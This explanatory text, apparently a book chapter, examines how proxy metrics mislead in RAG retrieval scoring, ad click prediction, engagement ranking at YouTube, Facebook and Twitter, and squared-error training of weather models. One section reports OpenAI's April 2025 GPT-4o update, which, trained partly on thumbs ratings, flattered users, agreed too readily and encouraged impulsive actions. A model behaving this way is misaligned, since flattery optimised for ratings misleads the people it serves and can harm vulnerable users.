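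Some results support the hypothesis. *AuthTrace* (2026), which tests search within a single author's writings, reports that the correctness of a system's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of needed evidence it found, but no clear relationship with the share of retrieved passages that were useful. Answers kept improving as the number of passages rose from 5 to 15, even though more of them were irrelevant.

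In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) added four long documents on the same topic to the one that held the answer. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.7% for gpt-5-mini, from 74.4% to 68.2% for grok-4.3 and from 73.3% to 72.6% for gemini-3.5-flash. With four unrelated documents of similar length, gpt-5-mini scored 74.8%, so most of its drop came from the shared topic rather than the extra text.

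Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found much larger drops with distractors that a language model had written for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on one set of questions, but only from 65.6% to 64.0% on another. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, showed the reverse pattern, losing about 5 points on the first set and 23 on the second. Text written to mislead is probably harder to ignore than the real documents in MUDDLE, so these results may overstate the problem for an ordinary document collection, but they are more relevant to a web search that can return misleading pages. Either way, a fixed penalty such as γ = 1/3 won't suit every model and collection.

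### Choosing a search system

nDCG is still in common use. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used it to score the search step in 167 versions of a RAG system, alongside a separate score for *faithfulness*, meaning whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The components that raised nDCG were not the same as those that raised faithfulness, and improving one could lower the other. A team that tunes its search by nDCG alone may therefore choose the wrong components.

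A score that better reflects which passages help the model doesn't always lead to a better choice of search system. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) kept the nDCG formula but gave credit only to passages with evidence for the answer. They chose among 11 search systems using ordinary nDCG and this stricter version, then compared the resulting answers on held-out topics. With a standard prompt, choosing by the stricter score led to no better answers. With a prompt that asked the model to cover more of the distinct facts in the passages, it raised answer quality by 0.03 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither score could predict which systems would give better answers on a new topic.

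In a final experiment, they used the evidence judgements to filter the passages. Human annotators confirmed that the filter tended to keep passages with useful evidence. Two language models then graded the same answers. Qwen3-30B's grades showed a small improvement over random filtering, while Claude Sonnet 5's showed none.

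## Click-through rate from advertising to news feeds and chatbots

Search engines show advertisements next to their results, and most charge the advertiser only when someone clicks. An advertisement's *click-through rate* is the share of its appearances that lead to a click. Search engines predict this rate, and video sites and social networks later used similar predictions of clicks, viewing time and comments to decide what to show people, a practice called *engagement ranking*. But while a click on an advertisement usually earns the search engine money, a click on a video doesn't necessarily mean the viewer liked it.

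### Why clicks suit advertising

According to Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, in *Predicting Clicks*, most search engines in 2007 ordered advertisements mainly by expected revenue:

$$E[\text{revenue}] = P(\text{click}) \times \text{price per click}.$$

Here are two imaginary advertisements competing for the top position.

| Advertisement | Price per click | Click-through rate | Revenue per 1,000 views |
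|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 1% | $20 |
| B | $0.50 | 6% | $30 |

The search engine should show B first, although A's owner offers four times as much per click. To do this reliably, it needs accurate click probabilities, not just the correct order of ads by click-through rate. If a model estimated B's click-through rate at 3%, it would still rank B above A for clicks, but B's predicted revenue would be only $15, so the search engine would show A first.

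A search engine can estimate an old advertisement's click-through rate by counting clicks, but this takes a long time for a new one. If the true rate is 5%, the engine must show the advertisement 1,000 times to be 85% confident that its estimate is within one percentage point. Richardson and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the rate from the text of the advertisement, the page it links to and the results of similar advertisements. They used cross-entropy as the loss and KL divergence as the metric, which both suit the task because they reward correct probabilities.

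The same formula works for other kinds of payment. Kocher and Arun (2026), in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*, describe advertising on eBay, where some sellers pay a share of the price only if the item sells. Here the formula multiplies the probability of a sale by the price and the seller's rate. In an auction, earlier bids have already secured part of the fee, so Kocher and Arun count only the extra revenue expected from showing the item once more. eBay uses a simplified version, which raised revenue in its tests.

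In each case, the model predicts the event that triggers the payment. Richardson and colleagues also assumed that showing people advertisements they want to click on makes them more satisfied. A recommendation system that ranks videos by clicks depends on this assumption, although the revenue formula doesn't.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

In early 2011, YouTube's engineers set its recommendation system to maximise clicks, according to Business Insider. Views rose sharply, but people often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any. In a later account, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a promising title and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, then tries another and finds the same thing. Measured by clicks, three bad recommendations in a row do better than a single good one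 that might have kept the fan watching tennis for twenty minutes.

In March 2012 YouTube announced that it would base its recommendations mainly on the time people spent watching. Its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares the old method to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, so YouTube told creators that cutting their videos short or padding them out would not help. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and noted that longer viewing also gave creators more chances to earn money.

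Views immediately fell by 20%, and total viewing time rose. The company accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value. But it was now trying to increase viewing time, so the rise was weak evidence that viewers were happier.

YouTube later acknowledged that some viewing time is worth more than others, such as time spent learning a language or a recipe rather than staying up late watching random videos. The company now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings that everyone else would have given. YouTube checks the predictions against answers that it kept out of the training data.

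### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. He said Facebook would continue to demote posts that goaded people into commenting.

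Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change, and he presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

Facebook measured "meaningful" interaction by giving a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. It then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, a post with 20 significant comments scores 600 points, more than a post with 500 likes. These weights don't depend on tone, so an argument can score as high as a friendly conversation.

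The change had some of the intended effects. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Researchers at the company found that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares, which the new ranking weighted heavily.

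Publishers and political parties also changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that its most divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad material. Both had an interest in their own reach, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the user surveys. But the surveys don't separate the new ranking's effects from those of other changes on Facebook that year.

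Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests on posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if doing so materially reduced the interaction score. In 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

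A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is an argument against blaming the ranking for political division in general, but it doesn't address the complaint that the score rewarded the wrong posts.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Economists distinguish *revealed preference*, which they infer from what people do, from *stated preference*, which is what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, later published in *PNAS Nexus* (2025). At the time of the experiment, Twitter ranked posts by predicting actions such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

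In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users through an online survey platform. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and had each participant rate both, so differences between users could not explain the results.

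For each tweet, participants reported which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. The table gives the difference in their answers between the tweets the algorithm chose and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
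| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | -0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

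Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one, so by that measure they preferred the algorithm. When asked, users expressed a much weaker preference for the algorithm's tweets, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and -1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell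 a lot without a rise in exposure to the reader's own side.

The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from political opponents that readers would welcome. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit measured immediate reactions, not lasting changes in opinion. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over up to three months.

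### A model of users who stay too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest eats them all. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, just as a platform can't tell from a long session whether the user is glad to have stayed.

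Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's real benefit. After each item, such as a video or post, the reflective self still wants to continue with probability $q$. The impulsive self finds an item irresistible with probability $p$, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. The researchers call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. Each item is worth $v$ on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards. Each item also takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere.

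A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants to see $1/(1-q)$ items on average, with a net benefit of $v-W$ from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, each at a cost of $W$. The expected length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self decides not to visit, and both quantities are zero. The table shows the results for $v=2$ and $W=1$.

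| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Still more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Sessions of 19 and 20 items look almost the same to the platform, but one gives the user a benefit of 1 and the other a benefit of 20. If the platform can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. If it makes the content any more moreish, the user quits altogether, after a long period in which every test seemed to show an improvement.

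The platform in this model tries to help its users but fails because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. If irresistible videos are also more valuable, longer sessions can go with greater benefit, up to a point. The model doesn't show how often real platforms have passed that point, and it assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the user.

### When creators respond to the ranking

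The Polish party and BuzzFeed adapted to Facebook's score, but the model above does not include such adaptation. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations by investing in quality, which users like, or in tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less investment. Users consume an item only if its value to them is at least zero, the value of their alternative.

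Suppose all users are alike, tricks take no effort to add, and an item made without tricks or effort has a value of 1. Under engagement ranking, creators compete by adding tricks until an item is barely worth consuming, so its value falls to 0. If the platform instead picks items at random, creators gain nothing from tricks or quality, so they add neither, and users get the original value of 1.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users strictly worse off than random recommendations when all users have the same tolerance for tricks, the cost of tricks stays below a certain bound, and an effortless item already has a positive value. If that value is zero or negative, users get no benefit from either method. With two groups of users who differ in their tolerance for tricks, either method can be better for users. In the cases they construct, engagement ranking is better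 when the groups' tolerances are fairly similar and worse when they differ enough.

They also found that making tricks more expensive can lower the quality of what people consume. If all users are alike and creators still need tricks to compete, higher costs leave them with less to spend on quality. The result depends on the model's assumption that users can judge an item before they consume it, but real clickbait often works because users can't.

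When users differ enough, a platform can get more engagement by ranking items by quality than by ranking them by engagement, because creators then make better items. Platforms usually can't observe quality directly, but a rough estimate from occasional user feedback might be enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot companies also use users' behaviour to decide which version of a model to release. In an A/B test, they give some users a new version and compare their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. In its tests of ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.

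On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The release was complete the next day, a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

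OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

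Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable user data. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Thumbs ratings had served both as a training signal and as one of the measures in the A/B test, so the test was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please its raters.

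OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Unlike a click, a thumbs-up is a stated preference, but people give it right after reading an answer, when they may not yet know whether the advice was good. In its fuller account, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests.

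A separate New York Times investigation included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the investigation, describes how OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a few. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

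According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the newspaper also found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI's own accounts mention patterns of use but not return rates. In The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, whereas OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

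The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April update, which was available for only a few days. Some of the troubling conversations had taken place by March, and the version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

High return rates don't necessarily mean that a chatbot benefits its users. A person may deliberately return to a chatbot that always agrees, without knowing how its agreement affects their judgement. HH did well on return rates too. Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that return rates are a better measure than time spent, because it assumes that the reflective self decides whether to visit, so a user who keeps coming back must be getting some benefit.

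OpenAI was still trying to attract users back. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. They are an unusual group, but by protesting they stated a preference for the model that critics considered too agreeable.

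### The case for behavioural signals

Platforms have a record of behaviour for almost every item they show, whereas most people never fill in a survey. These records matter most for new or obscure items, which might otherwise get no ratings. Behaviour is also informative, on average, about what people prefer. YouTube finds that people tend to be more satisfied with videos they like or share, and even in the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall.

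Surveys have biases of their own. Respondents may differ from people who don't answer, and they get tired. Milli and colleagues asked each participant about roughly twenty tweets and excluded anyone who failed attention checks, but could not rule out an effect of fatigue. People may also misreport what they value. If someone asks for more documentaries because it sounds respectable, but watches football every evening and enjoys it, the viewing record is the better guide.

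Engagement and satisfaction can also move together. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos, viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. YouTube says its current goals are to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. A YouTube director told PPC Land that time spent may matter more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. Meta, which owns Facebook, also combines different signals, including deliberate actions such as comments and passive ones such as viewing a post.

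For news and scientific topics, YouTube has human evaluators assess the accuracy and reputation of sources, with doctors advising on medical videos. It doesn't rely on viewers' behaviour and ratings alone to rank these videos, because a viewer may give five stars to one claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube trains a model on the evaluators' judgements and applies it to the rest of the site.

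## Squared error as the training loss of weather models

Meteorologists scored forecasts by squared error long before anyone trained a neural network to predict the weather, and it was the usual score in the weather papers that Gneiting surveyed. Squared error is also a default loss in machine learning, so developers trained the first global weather networks to minimise much the same quantity that meteorologists would later use to judge them. The networks scored very well, but they also learned to forecast weaker storms when the storms' positions were uncertain.

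### The double penalty

Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. The table gives the squared error of three forecasts, summed over both towns.

| Forecast | Wind in A | Wind in B | Error if storm hits A | Error if storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm in A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| No storm | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
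| Moderate wind in both | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If the storm hits B, the first forecast is penalized 400 for missing it there and another 400 for predicting a storm in A. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. A forecast that puts the right storm in slightly the wrong place scores worse than one with no storm. The forecast with the lowest squared error on average is a moderate wind in both towns, which is certain not to happen.

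### From physical equations to learned models

Traditional forecasting programs start with the current state of the atmosphere and solve equations for how air moves and heats up. They don't use squared error in the calculation, so they don't weaken a storm just because its position is uncertain. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that, for these programs, the double penalty mainly made it harder to evaluate improvements. A finer grid, for example, produces more small features that the program can misplace.

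*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) introduced a neural network of the same name, which Google DeepMind trained on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as input for the next. Its training minimised squared error over up to 12 of these steps, or three days.

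GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Its root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) was lower than that of ECMWF's best single forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). But its forecasts became blurrier at longer lead times. To test whether this explained its advantage, Lam and colleagues blurred each set of forecasts by the amount that minimized its RMSE. GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the combinations, so blurring explains little of its lead. They acknowledged that the blurring could still make GraphCast's forecasts less useful for some purposes.

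Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median of the possible outcomes. The median can omit a storm altogether. If a storm will hit one of three towns with equal probability, each town has a two-in-three chance of staying calm, so the median forecast is calm for all three.

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts lacked detail at scales below about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are only about 30 km apart. In a sample from September 2023, its vertical air movements, which are closely linked to rain, were about 40% weaker than in a physics-based forecast of similar resolution. Five and a half days ahead, it predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri, while ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957 hPa. The actual pressure was 944 hPa,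 and lower pressure means a stronger storm. Yet Pangu-Weather had a slightly lower RMSE than the physics-based model when forecasting three to ten days ahead.

### Why smoothing lowers the error

Subich and colleagues show why a model trained on squared error produces smooth forecasts. Let $Y$ be the quantity to predict, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The forecast $X$ also has a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $r$ with $Y$. The expected squared error is then

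$$E[(X-Y)^2] = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY] = s^2 + 1 - 2sr = (s-r)^2 + 1 - r^2 .$$

For a given correlation $r$, the error is smallest when $s = r$. A forecast that varies as much as the real weather has $s = 1$, and one that always predicts the average has $s = 0$.

| Correlation | Realistic ($s=1$) | Smoothed ($s=r$) | Flat ($s=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

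At any correlation below 0.5, such as 0.4, the realistic forecast has a larger squared error than the flat one. Since small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, a model can reduce its error by weakening the small ones more as the lead time grows.

Training follows this pattern. Subich and colleagues tracked features about 400 km across in a coarser version of GraphCast. The features' amplitude fell quickly at first, then partly recovered as the model learned to predict them, and it stayed close to the correlation throughout. A model therefore also smooths features it hasn't yet learned to predict, even if a better model could predict them. This may be one reason why Bonavita found less fine detail in the first day of Pangu-Weather's forecasts than in the average of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

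### A loss that keeps the detail

To correct the smoothing, Subich and colleagues split the error by scale. They describe each weather map as a sum of *spherical harmonics*, which are wave patterns on a sphere. Wavenumber $k$ corresponds to a wavelength of about 40,000/$k$ km. Let $a_k$ be the forecast's amplitude at that scale and $b_k$ the real amplitude. The *coherence* $c_k$ is the correlation between the two patterns, so it measures whether the features are in the right places. The squared error is

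$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left[(a_k-b_k)^2 + 2a_kb_k(1-c_k)\right].$$

The first term penalises the wrong amount of variation, and the second penalises misplaced features. But the second term also contains the forecast's amplitude $a_k$, so a model can reduce the penalty for misplaced features by making them weaker. The modified loss removes this advantage:

$$\text{AMSE} = \sum_k \left[(a_k-b_k)^2 + 2\max(a_k^2,b_k^2)(1-c_k)\right].$$

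Suppose the real amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.6. Reducing the forecast's amplitude from 1 to 0.6 lowers the squared error from 0.80 to 0.64 but raises the modified loss from 0.80 to 0.96. Increasing the amplitude to 1.2 raises the modified loss to 1.19. The modified loss is lowest when the forecast's amplitude matches the real one, however low the coherence.

The researchers fine-tuned an existing version of GraphCast with this loss, using weather data from 2016 to 2021, and tested it on data from 2022. This took 26.2 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year.

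Fine-tuning reportedly improved GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different definitions. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the real variation (measured as squared amplitude) at a wavelength of 1,250 km. The fine-tuned model loses little detail, so its figure is instead the scale at which it starts to produce too much, about 160 km in longer forecasts. The improvement is clearly large, but the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure it exactly.

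Fine-tuning improved forecasts of tropical cyclones most. Five days ahead, the original and fine-tuned models both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Over the summer of 2022, the original model underestimated cyclone strength more at longer lead times. The fine-tuned model was about as accurate on strength as ECMWF's analysis of the current weather, which makes cyclones slightly too weak. The two models' position errors were equivalent. Fine-tuning also made forecasts of surface winds at North American weather stations more realistic, including the extremes. The original model's temperature extremes were already realistic, probably because temperatures near the ground depend heavily on elevation, which the model receives as an input.

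A sharper forecast should have a somewhat higher squared error, because smoothing reduces that error. In *FastNet* (2025), a second weather model fine-tuned with the modified loss had an RMSE a few percent higher than the same model fine-tuned with squared error.

NeuralGCM, from Google, combines physical equations with learned components. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues trained it with a squared error that leaves out more of the fine scales at longer lead times, plus a term that rewards a realistic amount of variation at each scale. Its forecasts were sharper than GraphCast's, despite a coarser grid, but blurrier than ECMWF's physics-based ones. Since its physical equations also produce fine detail, it is unclear how much the loss contributed to the sharpness.

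### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Another solution is to produce many forecasts, called an *ensemble*, instead of one. In the two-town example, half of them would put a full-strength storm in A and half in B. Weather services already make ensembles with physics-based models by running them repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) uses a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible weather map. Different noise produces a different forecast. The loss for the refinement steps is still squared error, but each finished forecast is one possible outcome rather than an average of them all. Individual GenCast forecasts were sharp even 15 days ahead, while the average of 50 was blurry, like GraphCast's forecasts.

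An ensemble also gives probabilities, which people need when deciding whether to prepare for rare events. If preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a heatwave exceeds 5%. For extreme heat at this ratio of cost to harm, Price and colleagues estimated that GenCast's forecasts had 1.9 times the economic value of those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

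Researchers usually score ensembles by the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For one quantity at one place, with $M$ forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, define it as

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j| ,$$

where the second sum counts each pair of forecasts once. The first term is the average distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for differences between the forecasts. Lower is better. In town A, the wind will be either 0 or 20. Two forecasts of 10 score 10 in either case, while one forecast of 0 and one of 20 score 10 − 5 = 5. With a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error.

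GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Lang and colleagues used a version of the CRPS as the training loss for their model, AIFS-CRPS, which receives random noise as an extra input and learns to turn it into realistic differences between forecasts.

The model was trained with only two or four forecasts at a time, which makes the standard CRPS biased. A "fair" version corrects this by replacing $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$, where $M$ is the number of forecasts. But if one of two forecasts matches the outcome exactly, the fair score is zero whatever the other one is. The training loss was therefore a mixture of 95% fair and 5% standard CRPS. The forecasts stayed sharp throughout, and at medium range the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times.

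Another part of the GraphCast experiment shows that a good CRPS doesn't guarantee realistic detail. To rule out the effect of extra training, Subich and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. They formed each ensemble from nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart but predicted the same moment. The table gives the CRPS at an average lead time of five days. Geopotential is closely related to the height at which the air has a given pressure.

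| Version of GraphCast | Geopotential | Temperature | Humidity | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Fine-tuned on squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Fine-tuned on absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Fine-tuned on the modified loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Extra training on squared error produced more than half of the modified loss's improvement on geopotential and temperature. Absolute error did about as well on those two and better on humidity and wind. Only the modified loss kept the fine detail, but it made short-range rain forecasts worse, probably because rain is local and never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly.

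The CRPS can miss such differences because it scores each place separately. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, showed that for simple waves with random positions, forecasts with the wrong wavelength scored as well as those with the right one. In AIFS-CRPS, this led to too much small-scale variation, the opposite of the problem with squared error. They fixed most of it by splitting each map into a smooth part and the remaining detail and scoring the two separately, which left the overall CRPS nearly unchanged.

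*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) later compared several such losses and found that every method that explicitly scored different scales made the maps more realistic.

### Record-breaking weather

Some errors on extremes will probably remain even with a better loss. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten weather models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS. All the models trained on squared error lost fine detail, whatever their network design. The models underestimated extremes such as the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest and the 2021 freeze in Texas, and the error grew in proportion to how far conditions went beyond the usual range.

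Garg and colleagues argue that this applies to any model that learns only from past weather, because such a model has no examples of a new record. If so, a loss that preserves variation can restore the strength of a typical hurricane in a forecast, but it can't supply examples of heat that has never occurred.

### When a smooth forecast is the right one

A smooth forecast suits someone who wants the average. Suppose a gas supplier needs to estimate demand ten days ahead, and demand rises steadily as the temperature falls. The average temperature gives the average demand, and a sharp map with a cold front in the wrong place would add error. Kochkov and colleagues found that beyond about seven days, the average of an ensemble had a considerably lower RMSE than any of the single forecasts they tested. Bonavita also considers smooth models useful where large weather systems matter most and the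 user doesn't need a physically consistent map.

Squared error trains a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which doesn't work for estimating quantities that respond unevenly to the weather. Until a wind turbine reaches its maximum output, its power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to be 4 or 10 metres per second, the average speed is 7, but the average power is about 55% higher than the power at 7. A west wind and an equally strong east wind also average to no wind, and Price and colleagues found that GraphCast greatly underestimated wind speeds for this reason.

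An ensemble can serve both kinds of user. The gas supplier can average the forecast temperatures, and the wind farm can calculate the power from each forecast before averaging.

### What weather services use

ECMWF runs both kinds of learned model alongside its physics-based one. AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, became operational in February 2025. ECMWF trained it on squared error, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). In July it added AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts trained with the CRPS. According to its newsletter, ECMWF chose CRPS training over diffusion because it was more accurate in tests and needs only one run of the network per forecast step.

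ECMWF's user guide *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* notes that the ensemble's forecasts lack the smoothing seen in AIFS Single and identify extremes better. However, some windstorms are still weaker than in the physics-based ensemble. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF switched AIFS ENS to the multi-scale loss. It also stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

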